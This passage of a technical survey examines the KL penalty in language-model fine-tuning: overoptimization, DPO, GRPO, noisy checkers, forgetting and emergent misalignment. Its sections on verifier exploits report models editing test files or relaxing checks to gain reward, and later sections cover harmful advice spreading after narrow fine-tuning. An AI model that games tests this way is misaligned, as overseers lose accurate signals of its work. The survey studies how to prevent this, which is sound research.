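The entropy bonus and the KL penalty also differed in strength. Çağatan and Akgün divided the bonus by the length of the response, to stop the policy from earning more by writing longer text, but they didn't divide the KL penalty. For a summary of 53 tokens, the longest allowed, even the largest bonus gave each nat of log-probability a weight of 0.009, compared with 0.05 for the KL penalty. They ran each setting only once, and the middle-sized model oddly did worst, but the collapse of the 2.8B model at all six bonuses is still hard to attribute to chance. Keeping the policy close to a model that writes sensible text seems to stabilize it in a way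 that a general preference for randomness doesn't.

### Equal scores, different summaries

A method can also match PPO's divergence and proxy reward yet produce responses of different quality. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) develops an algorithm, KLQ, from the formula that expresses reward through the ratio of the optimal policy to the reference. KLQ uses this ratio to predict how much reward each next token will lead to, and corrects the prediction with the rewards that responses receive. Correcting the prediction changes the policy, because the prediction is written in terms of the policy's probabilities.

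Brown and colleagues swept β for KLQ and for PPO, around a default of 0.05, on Reddit summaries and on conversations with an assistant. Both algorithms gave about the same proxy reward at a given divergence. The curves of reward against divergence weren't monotonic, although in theory a policy allowed more divergence can always earn at least as much proxy reward. They attributed this to training noise, and noise on that scale could hide a modest effect of the penalty in any sweep with one run per setting.

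KLQ's responses nevertheless had the higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4o mini, at every β tested on both tasks. The evidence is weak because each comparison used only 32 prompts, so a true win rate of 50% would often be measured as 59% or 41%. If the difference is real, a graph of proxy reward against KL misses something that matters to readers of the responses, and two algorithms can implement the same penalty with different results.

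### Direct preference methods

DPO and similar methods also overoptimize, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries, using three of these methods and seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as β decreased and the divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula for gold reward fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, though a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as the formula.

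Training for longer had much the same effect as lowering β. With a weak penalty, most models performed best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse as their divergence kept growing. This resembles the early-stopping result for PPO, where a strong penalty and a short run had similar effects.

The three methods all push up the same margin,

m = β · log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β · log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

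where y_w is the response people preferred and y_l the one they rejected. DPO minimizes −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function. This loss keeps falling as m grows, so training on a finite set of comparisons never has a reason to stop. A method called IPO minimizes (m − 1)² instead, which is lowest at m = 1. At β = 0.1, that means multiplying the odds of the preferred response by exp(10), or about 22,000, and no further. IPO ended at smaller divergences than DPO for the same β, and overoptimized less. SLiC, which stops pushing once m exceeds 1, nevertheless performed much like DPO.

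None of these losses limits what happens to responses outside the data. Suppose people have compared only two responses and split evenly between them, and the reference gives both the same probability. A policy that gives each response half the time minimizes the DPO loss, but so does one that gives each 1% of the time and a third, unrated response the other 98%. An explicit KL penalty would be large if the reference rarely gave that third response, but the DPO loss has no term for it. Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted probability onto unseen responses in a small simulated task.

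A strong penalty also failed to keep DPO models from using response length as a shortcut. Length explained more of what the models had learned to favor when the divergence was smaller. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little room to change learns the simplest feature first. A developer also could not have found the best β from the training statistics, because within each model size, accuracy at predicting people's choices had no visible relation to the win rate.

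Later experiments mostly agree with these results. Resets helped reinforcement learning a lot in Ackermann and colleagues' summarization experiment, but they changed DPO's win rates by less than two points in either direction. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because DPO has no reward model, so there are no sharp peaks for resets to avoid. Çağatan and Akgün tried SimPO, which replaces the reference with a fixed margin. On the 1B Pythia model, it overoptimized at a learning rate where DPO worked well, but performed well at a fifth of that rate. They also report being unable to reproduce the results of Huang and colleagues' chi-squared method, which weakens the case made for that penalty in the previous section.

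### Exploits that the model has already learned

In coding tasks, a policy may be able to pass the tests by tampering with them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but not in which direction. The penalty keeps this exploit rare only if the reference policy seldom uses it and the divergence is small.

The earlier formula for how much divergence a given accuracy requires also applies to exploits. If the reference model exploits the reward in one of every thousand responses, a limit of 0.1 nats keeps the fine-tuned model's rate below 4%. A limit of 6 nats, the lower of Ziegler and colleagues' two targets, allows the rate to exceed 90%.

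*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows how much the outcome of fine-tuning depends on the reference model's existing behavior. Its tasks let a model earn the reward by editing the test file or relaxing the check in the solution file. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had first learned from worked examples, some of which showed cheating. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and then ran the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and true reward reached about 0.78. A KL penalty toward a reference trained on the unfiltered examples would have protected the cheating along with the model's other behavior.

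In some cases the penalty preserves cheating that training would have reduced. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compares trained policies with the filtered model, which is the reference restricted to responses that the checker accepts. In one setting, training lowered the share of exploits to 0.10 below the filtered model's. Raising β to 0.3 returned the share to the filtered model's level and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The paper concludes that the penalty is "not a free defense", because it helps only if the reference's mix of honest and dishonest solutions is better than the mix training would otherwise reach.

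### Better trade-offs and shorter journeys

A method improves the trade-off if it achieves higher true reward at the same divergence, or higher true reward than the ordinary penalty achieves at any β. Reference resets meet the first standard in the summarization experiment. Gradient regularization appears to meet the second on AlpacaFarm, though the sweep tried only two to five values of β and may have missed the best one. In the experiment with a judge model, gradient regularization may only have beaten the ordinary penalty with a poorly chosen β.

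Most of the evidence suggests that the ordinary KL penalty makes the model move less far along the same curve. Gao and colleagues measured this, and the direct preference sweeps look similar. The penalty's rescue of the 1.5B mathematics model could also fit this reading, but final accuracies alone can't show whether stopping an unpenalized run early would have worked as well. IPO's advantage over DPO may also come mostly from smaller divergence.

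The main exception is AlpacaFarm, where the penalty beat early stopping at all three model sizes. A fair test would tune the unpenalized runs as many times as the penalized ones, save checkpoints often enough to catch the peak, and compare true reward at equal KL divergence.

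## Reasoning training with and without the penalty

At the penalized optimum, the true reward changes with 1/β at the rate Cov(V, r), the covariance between an answer's true value V and its score r. If a program scores the answers, is always right, and correctness is all the designers want, V and r are equal. The covariance is then a variance, which is never negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers the true reward and the turning point seen in RLHF disappears. A case for keeping the penalty then has to rest on checkers that make mistakes, runs that fail before they reach an optimum, or things the reward doesn't count, such as the variety of solutions.

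The penalty may also subtract more reward in reasoning training. A model that learns to check its own work or to reason at greater length changes the probabilities of many tokens in every response. If the average divergence is 0.01 nats per token, a 10,000-token response has a divergence of 100 nats. At β = 0.04 the penalty subtracts 4 units of reward, when a correct answer earns only 1. At β = 0.001 it subtracts 0.1. In theory the divergence could be much smaller. Raising accuracy from 10% to 90% requires only 1.76 nats if probability moves from wrong responses to correct ones and nothing else changes. A network can't always make such a specific change, because it learns general habits and not a separate probability for each response.

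### Where GRPO puts the penalty

The usual algorithm for RLVR is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. For each problem, the policy writes a group of responses. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response. If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct responses get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58.

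*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes how the objective uses two policies besides the one being trained. The first is the recent policy that generated the group of responses, and PPO-style clipping limits movement away from it. The second is the frozen starting model, and GRPO subtracts β times the trained policy's KL divergence from it. Ziegler and colleagues included the penalty in the reward, but GRPO keeps it separate, so the normalization rescales the reward but not the penalty.

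If the policy solves a hard problem 1% of the time, all eight responses fail in 92% of groups. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so only the penalty acts, and it pulls the policy back toward the reference. At β = 0, the group contributes nothing to the gradient. When one of the eight responses is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65, so a rare success still has a large effect on the update.

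### Recipes that drop the term

DAPO, a GRPO recipe from 2025, drops the KL term, and later papers often cite it when they do the same. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) follows DAPO because the term may restrict exploration. *Learning When to Think* (2026), which trains a model to decide how much reasoning a question needs, gives a more specific argument. The starting model rarely answers quickly or stops reasoning early, so a penalty for moving away from it would discourage the behavior that training is supposed to find. This is plausible, but both papers left the term out instead of varying it, so they don't measure its effect.

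*Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, drops the KL term because its two GPUs didn't have enough memory for both a policy and a reference model. *DeepTool* (2026) includes a KL term in its objective, but its table of settings gives the coefficient as 0.0. Its formula is also for a single update per batch, so the policy being updated is still the one that wrote the responses, and clipping has no effect. Only the learning rate then limits how far the policy moves.

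*AGPO* (2026) varies only β while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with a variant of GRPO. The table averages the reported results over five mathematics benchmarks.

| β | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7% | 77.4% |
| 0.0005 | 43.0% | 77.1% |
| 0.001 | 42.5% | 77.0% |

Single-attempt accuracy fell on all five benchmarks each time β rose. The benchmarks all test the same trained models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate experiments. If the drop is real, the penalty must slow or redirect training before it reaches the optimal policy, because even with the penalty at β = 0.001, that policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1000). Larger coefficients can do more harm, as in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with a rule-based check.

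The same paper reports that at β = 0 performance declines noticeably after hundreds of updates. Removing the penalty therefore improved accuracy at the run length the developers chose, but did not let them train indefinitely. The developers attribute the success of β = 0 to their algorithm, which learns mostly by making wrong answers less likely, and they expect ordinary GRPO and PPO to depend more on the penalty.

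### Collapse under sparse reward

The clearest collapse at β = 0 is in *Target Policy Optimization*, where Kaddour (2026) trained a two-layer transformer from scratch to reverse strings made up of two symbols. The model received a reward only if its entire answer was right. For strings of length 10, random guessing succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, and each batch contained 800 attempts, so early batches averaged less than one success. The table gives the share of wrong answers at the end of training, averaged over 20 runs.

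| String length | GRPO, β = 0.04 | GRPO, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% |

Without the penalty, the error rose during training when it should have fallen. The penalty bought run stability here, and accuracy came with it.

Kaddour's penalty measured divergence from the policy that had written the current batch rather than from a fixed reference, because the model had no pretrained version to stay close to. Training took several steps on each batch, so after the first step the policy no longer matched the one that had produced the responses, and the penalty kept the two from drifting too far apart. The reference changed with each new batch. Like clipping, such a penalty limits each update but not the total distance from the starting model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a reasoning model needs a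 penalty to keep it close to its original behavior. Kaddour also trained language models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, but the grade-school mathematics runs all kept a small penalty of β = 0.001, so they don't test the effect of removing it.

In a further test at length 8, with 32 attempts per problem, Kaddour's program ignored every group whose responses had equal rewards, and the final error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. About 90% of groups at the start of training contained no success, so their advantages were all zero, but the penalty still applied to them. Kaddour's explanation is that once the other groups have moved the shared network, the penalty on these groups pulls it back toward the policy that generated the batch.

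Kaddour's own algorithm uses a much stronger anchor to the recent policy and still learns faster. For each group of responses it computes the target

q(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(u(y))

where u is the standardized reward, and trains the policy to match q. This is the formula for the best penalized policy with β = 1 and the recent policy as the reference, restricted to the sampled responses. At length 10 it reached an error of 7.4%, but without the factor π_old the error exceeded 99%. A penalty of β = 1 toward a frozen model would have allowed very little learning, because it would multiply the odds of a correct answer by only 2.7 if a correct answer earned 1. When the reference moves, small steps add up.

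An experiment on a visual task gives some support for penalizing drift from the starting model. *Where to Look* (2026) tests whether models can explore a scene to reach a target viewpoint. A model trained on worked examples succeeded 24.8% of the time. Further training with a single-turn version of GRPO lowered success to 15.0% at β = 0.05 and to 9.4% at β = 0.01. The model also got worse at deciding when to stop. The stronger penalty preserved more true reward, but skipping the further training would have preserved the most. The runs didn't diverge, so instability didn't cause the drop. The result resembles overoptimization in RLHF.

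### Checkers that make mistakes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked how much error in a checker RLVR can tolerate. They summarize a checker by

J = (share of correct answers it accepts) − (share of wrong answers it accepts)

A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that guesses has J = 0. In their theory of GRPO without a penalty, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero if J is positive, and errors in the checker only slow this down. If J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

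They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and flipping the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of validation problems before training. After two passes over the data, it solved 20.8% with a perfect checker, 13.4% with a checker that accepted correct and wrong answers equally often (J = 0), and 0.16% with one that accepted 50% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones (J = −0.1). None of these runs used a KL penalty (β = 0).

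Rad and colleagues studied the penalty only in theory. They find that any β above zero replaces the sudden reversal at J = 0 with a gradual change, and that training settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers. In their equations, the mixture depends partly on the learning rate. The formula for the best penalized policy gives the same pattern more simply. A correct answer earns more than a wrong one by J on average, so the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β). Starting from 12.8% accuracy, this gives:

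| J | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 0.3 | 16.5% | 74.7% | 99.6% |
| 0 | 12.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 11.7% | 5.1% | 1.2% |

The penalty therefore provides reward stability, meaning that a slightly worse checker produces only a slightly worse policy. At β = 0.04 the change is still steep, and moving J from 0.1 to −0.1 would lower accuracy from 64% to 1.2%. GRPO makes it steeper, because dividing rewards by their standard deviation widens the gap between them. The penalty also lowers final accuracy when the checker is noisy but informative. At J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that training without the penalty eventually reaches full accuracy. With β = 0.1, accuracy stops at about 75%, so errors in the checker reduce final accuracy as well as slowing training.

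When J is negative, even the strongest penalty can only return the policy to the reference. Rad and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty for stability, not as a substitute for an accurate checker.

Their model assumes that the checker's errors are random, which makes J look more reassuring than it is. Suppose a test suite accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, so J = 0.85. If the accepted wrong answers all use one trick that always passes, the trick earns 1 and a correct answer earns 0.9 on average. In a model with 12.8% accuracy, the trick starts out about a third as common as correct answers. The best policy uses the two about equally often at β = 0.1, uses the trick four times as often at β = 0.04, and uses only the trick at β = 0. As with the exploits in *Wrong the Same Way*, how much the penalty helps depends on the mix of answers the reference model already produces.

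### Moving the penalty to the questions

A language model assigns a probability to the text of a question as well as to the answers. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) observed that the probabilities of the training questions drifted far from the reference during GRPO, even when a penalty kept the responses close to it. With the usual penalty on responses set at 0.01, the divergence was 0.97 for questions and 0.06 for responses. When they penalized the questions instead, the divergence fell to 0.004 for questions and rose to 0.10 for responses.

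If a model could set the probability of a question independently of the probabilities of its possible responses, this penalty would have no effect on its answers. The best response policy would be the same as at β = 0, with the same abrupt shifts when the reward changes. Any benefit therefore has to come from parameters that affect both the question and response probabilities.

Zhou and colleagues assess stability partly by accuracy at different sampling temperatures, which is a different property from run stability or reward stability. The table shows some of their results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems. RLOO is another algorithm that compares responses within a group.

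| Algorithm | KL penalty on | Accuracy, T up to 1.0 | Accuracy, T from 1.2 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Responses | 68.8% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | Questions | 80.9% | 38.0% |
| DAPO | Nothing | 68.2% | 14.0% |
| RLOO | Responses | 77.3% | 35.9% |

Replacing the response penalty in GRPO with a question penalty raised accuracy by 12 points. But RLOO with the ordinary penalty achieved most of the same gain over GRPO, so the difference may largely reflect a weak baseline. The timing of the final measurement, at step 240, also favored the new method because the GRPO run had just gotten worse. On one evaluation setup, GRPO's accuracy fell from 73.6% at step 200 to 58.4% at step 240. The full version of the new method, which also gives more weight to questions to which the reference model assigns high probability, scored 78.6% and 78.4% at those steps, so its lead grew from 5 points to 20.

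Zhou and colleagues also ran GRPO for 1,000 steps with the response penalty in place. After about 400 steps, accuracy fell sharply at high sampling temperatures, and the decline later spread to all temperatures. So a penalty toward a fixed model didn't guarantee a stable run. The question penalty made the decline much smaller but didn't rule out a sudden rise in entropy late in training.

One paper reports that GRPO failed to converge without any KL term, but that DAPO, also without one, did about as well as penalized GRPO. DAPO changes other parts of the algorithm, including the clipping range, so whether training converges without a KL term seems to depend on what else limits the updates.

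### Collapse from other causes

In most large training systems, one program generates responses and another updates the model. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. If they differ by a tenth of a percent on each of 1,000 tokens, always in the same direction, their probabilities for the full response differ by a factor of 2.7. The training program then treats the responses as samples from its own policy, although they came from a slightly different one.

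A reference penalty does little about this because the training program typically computes both probabilities in the penalty, the policy's and the reference's. The penalty can therefore be small even when the generating program's probabilities differ from both. The remedies act on the mismatch directly. Kaddour describes IcePop, which ignores tokens whose probabilities under the two programs differ by more than a set amount. The bound on mismatch in GLM-5's training serves the same purpose.

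Zhou and colleagues' measurements suggest how much such details can matter. They evaluated the same GRPO checkpoint, from step 240, under two settings for splitting the model across GPUs, and accuracy was 58.4% under one and 66.2% under the other. Both evaluations sampled responses, so chance may account for part of the difference, but at most earlier checkpoints the two settings agreed within about 2 points. Zhou and colleagues call the gap between training and evaluation accuracy reward hacking, but that diagnosis is uncertain because the way the model was run may have changed accuracy by several points.

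*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes a bias that can arise when other jobs on a shared cluster interrupt the generation of a response. If the system restarts the response from the beginning, short responses are more likely to finish, and the model learns to write shorter ones. DeepSeek's engineers save each token as the model produces it, so that generation can resume where it stopped. Without this fix, a KL penalty might slow the drift toward short answers, but the training data would still be biased.

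These failures also appear as a sudden drop in reward or entropy, so a collapse at β = 0 is not enough by itself to show that the missing penalty caused it.

### KL terms in the newest systems

Recent reports from large developers don't show a common practice on the reference penalty. GLM-5's reasoning training has none. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, using GRPO with settings close to those of its earlier models. *DeepSeek-V4* gives no value for β at that stage, and the use of GRPO alone doesn't show that the penalty was active. Among smaller projects, the search-agent work keeps a penalty toward the frozen starting model, while *DeepTool* and *Learning When to Think* set it to zero.

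KL divergence has a larger role in the next stage of DeepSeek's training. For V4, the developers replaced the previous model's final round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks with *on-policy distillation*, in which a single student model writes responses and learns to match the probabilities that more than ten specialists assign. Training minimizes a weighted sum of KL(π ‖ π_E) over the specialists, where π is the student and π_E is a specialist.

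This stage has no reward from a checker, but it is closely related to penalized reinforcement learning. For one specialist and any reference model,

−KL(π ‖ π_E) = E[log (π_E(y)/π_ref(y))] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over the student's responses. The right side is the penalized objective at β = 1, with a reward for responses that the specialist makes likelier than the reference did. The optimum is the specialist itself, however far its own training took it from the starting model. A developer can therefore train specialists with little or no penalty and still use a strong KL term to combine them.

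## Whether behavior outside the training task stays the same

The KL penalty compares the policy with its reference only on the training prompts. If developers train a model on mathematics problems, the penalty measures changes in its answers to those problems, but not changes in how it answers medical questions or whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Whether that other behavior stays the same depends on how changes to the network's shared parameters carry over from mathematics problems to other prompts.

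### What the penalty leaves out

Suppose a model has two parameters, g for a general tendency to give harmful advice and s for a tendency to do so only on medical questions. The log-odds of harmful advice rise by 3g + s on medical questions and by 3g on all others. Developers train the model on bad medical advice until the log-odds of harmful advice on medical questions have risen by 5.

Every pair of g and s with 3g + s = 5 fits the data equally well and has the same KL penalty, because the data and the penalty both involve only medical questions. The pair g = 0, s = 5 would leave the model's behavior on other questions unchanged. But gradient descent starting from zero changes g three times as fast as s, so it ends at g = 1.5, s = 0.5 and raises the log-odds of harmful advice on other questions by 3g = 4.5. If the model gave harmful advice 0.1% of the time before training, it gives it 13%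 of the time on medical questions and 8% of the time on other questions after training.

Strengthening the penalty on medical questions shrinks both increases by the same factor. A penalty on the other questions would penalize g but not s, which favors the narrow solution.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about GRPO's KL penalty, which can prevent forgetting only if the new prompts are sufficiently close to the old ones. The paper proves that the KL divergence on the old task, measured over text sampled from the old policy, limits how much reward on that task can fall. For example, by Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of 0.0001 nats per token over 500-token answers limits the drop in accuracy to 16 percentage points. Measuring this divergence requires the old prompts, which developers may no longer have.

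Even on the prompts the penalty covers, the average divergence can be small despite a large change in behavior, as in the earlier example of a backdoor. The penalty also only weakly discourages the new policy from dropping responses that the reference gives. Suppose the reference gives a response 10% of the time and the new policy gives it once in a million times. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is then 0.11 nats, while the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is 1.06.

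### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning (GRPO with no KL penalty) with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss on those benchmarks, whereas SFT lost old skills whenever it reached similar scores on the new one.

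They then found that KL(π_ref ‖ π), measured on the new task, predicted the loss under either method better than the other quantities they tried. They tested it first by taking a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and clothing, and training it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far its parameters had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the quadratic curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

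Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the researchers could calculate which perfectly accurate labeling was closest to the original network's behavior. The network forgot less after SFT on that labeling than after reinforcement learning. Forgetting in this small network therefore depended on which correct answers it learned to give, and reinforcement learning had no further advantage.

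Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why reinforcement learning stays close to the reference without a penalty. They prove that, under idealized conditions and with a pass-or-fail reward, it converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_ref). If the network can represent every policy, this is the filtered model described earlier, which keeps the reference's mix of correct answers. Without a penalty, d'Aliberti and colleagues' runs lost nearly all their variety, so real runs can end far from this model.

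The theorem and the predictor use opposite directions of the KL divergence. The predictor, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is infinite for the filtered model if the reference ever gives a wrong answer, because the filtered model never gives one. In the small network, KL(π ‖ π_ref), the direction that the usual penalty measures, predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

### On-policy data or the penalty

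Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether an explicit penalty explains why reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. The SFT examples were correct responses written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives results for the two larger models in percentage points. "Loss" is the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including two safety tests, so a negative loss is an improvement.

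| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

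These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Removing the penalty gave a similar balance of gains and losses, except in Llama models trained on instructions. Clipping can't explain the low forgetting either, because each batch of responses got only one update.

In most of these runs, though, GRPO caused so little forgetting that a penalty had almost nothing to prevent. The exception, Llama on instructions, is also the case in the table where GRPO caused the most forgetting. The experiment shows that models can retain old skills during reinforcement learning without a penalty, but it doesn't rule out that a penalty helps when training causes more forgetting.

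Chen and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to *on-policy data*, meaning responses that the model writes itself during training. They found that SFT on correct responses from the initial model caused severe forgetting. When the current model wrote new responses at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion on the chemistry task, where imitating the model's own correct answers worked much like GRPO. Training on both good and bad examples written by other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

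The two groups therefore agree that on-policy data matters and that an explicit penalty often isn't needed. They disagree about how well divergence explains forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(π_ref ‖ π) and the loss on other tasks. But that figure pools three tasks with very different ranges of divergence, with a maximum of 61 for instructions and 1,255 for arithmetic. The correlations within each task, calculated from their published data, are 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two.

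Each of these correlations rests on six runs and mostly reflects GRPO's combination of low divergence and low forgetting. Divergence was less useful for ranking the SFT runs. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on general knowledge lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0 when it imitated its own initial responses, but only 11.9 points at a divergence of 9.2 when it imitated the larger model.

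*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a more direct counterexample, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning retained old tasks better than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence in its outputs. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits that the old tasks relied on. If so, divergence on the new task can help predict forgetting but does not cause it.

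### A theory of what survives

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan study forgetting in a simplified model, a mixture that produces the old behavior with probability w and the new behavior with probability 1 − w. When the two behaviors don't overlap, SFT on new data alone minimizes a loss that contains the term log[1/(1 − w)], which falls from 0.69 at w = 0.5 to zero at w = 0. Training therefore eliminates the old behavior, even if the model could already produce it perfectly.

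In the paper's version of reinforcement learning, the model instead approaches a target in which the old behavior has a share a. The corresponding term is the KL divergence of the model's split between the two behaviors from the target's split. It is lowest when w, the old behavior's share in the model, equals a, so the old behavior survives because the target includes it. In KL-penalized training the target is π*, so a depends on the reward. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between the two behaviors and the old one's reward is lower by 1, then at β = 0.1 the old behavior's share in π* is 0.005%. The paper finds a similar risk in TTT-Discover, a recent training method whose objective can concentrate the model's probability on the higher-reward behavior unless the KL penalty is strong enough.

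A behavior can change in character even if its share of the model's outputs stays the same. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that reinforcement learning disturbs an already correct old behavior only to the extent that it overlaps with the new one. For two bell curves of equal width, a standard measure of overlap is exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between their centers in standard deviations. The overlap falls from 0.135 at δ = 4 to 0.0003 at δ = 8.

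In Chen and colleagues' simulations, reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT in preserving old behavior depends on the model already having a separate component that can learn the new skill. When the new component of the mixture started far from where it needed to go, the model forgot under reinforcement learning too. When the model was a single bell curve that had to cover both behaviors, reinforcement learning did slightly worse than SFT. In reaching the same level on the new behavior, the model lost 0.70 of the overlap with the old one under reinforcement learning and 0.64 under SFT.

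Mixing in old examples, called *replay*, also works differently in SFT and reinforcement learning. If 5% of SFT examples show the old behavior, the best w rises from zero to 5%. In reinforcement learning, replay doesn't change the optimum but ensures that training batches contain the old behavior. Without replay, if that behavior made up 5% of responses, 44% of batches of 16 responses would contain no example of it.

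However, the theory doesn't model prompts. It treats the old and new behaviors as alternative outputs of one distribution, whereas a deployed model usually shows them in response to different questions. The theory therefore can't predict whether training on medical questions will change the model's answers to other questions.

### Penalties against emergent misalignment

In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models trained to write code with hidden vulnerabilities began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The mechanism may resemble the example with g and s. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared models' internal activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The activations changed in moderately to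 highly similar ways on training prompts and unrelated test prompts. Changing the learning schedule didn't produce clearly better general behavior at the same training loss, so it may be hard to confine the bad behavior to the training task by adjusting the schedule alone.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty could prevent the spread (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, using about 5,400 examples of each. Because the training was SFT, β weighs the KL term against the imitation loss rather than a reward, so its values aren't comparable with those in reinforcement learning. They computed the penalty on the same harmful examples, with the original model as the reference. GPT-4o-mini then judged the answers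 to eight general questions, each in three formats, and to held-out questions from the training domain.

| Training data | General misalignment, no penalty | With β = 0.1 | In-domain misalignment, no penalty | With β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

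General misalignment fell by 90% to 92%, while the behavior in the training data fell by 31% to 62%. That behavior is harmful, but it shows how much of the fine-tuning data the model still learned. Results were similar for a 32-billion-parameter model.

The percentages make the penalty look more selective than it was, because the same reduction in log-odds lowers the rate of a rare behavior by a larger fraction. On the log-odds scale, the medical model kept about 52% of its general shift and 89% of its in-domain shift. These figures are rough because harmful answers were so rare before training. They still suggest that the penalty reduced the general shift by a larger share than the in-domain shift, even though it was applied only to the training examples.

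A weaker penalty sometimes gave a better trade-off. With the code data, β = 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and left insecure code at 50.2%. The same β halved general misalignment with the medical data without reducing in-domain learning, but cut it by only about a quarter with the legal data. At β = 0.3, general misalignment nearly disappeared in all four cases, but the model also learned little from its training data. Each figure comes from a single run, and the paper reports both 2.2% and 3.0% for the legal model at β = 0.1, so small differences mean little.

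### What the defense costs on harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty hinders learning on tasks that a customer might legitimately want a model to learn. In one task, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions whose symbols had swapped meanings, so that "+" might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on three versions of this task from 1% or less to between 30% and 38%, but with a penalty of β = 0.1, accuracy didn't improve at all. The same penalty didn't hinder learning on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model's score rose from 0% to 44.6% with the penalty and to 41.6% without it.

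The reference model's confidence may explain the difference. Suppose the training data always require a certain token and the penalty is the usual KL(π ‖ π_ref). At β = 0.1, the optimum gives the token a probability of 0.996 if the reference gave it 1%, but only 0.69 if the reference gave it one in a million. An answer that required ten of these one-in-a-million tokens would be entirely right only 2% of the time. The reference model was probably very confident about the meaning of "+", but may have been uncertain in Faroese.

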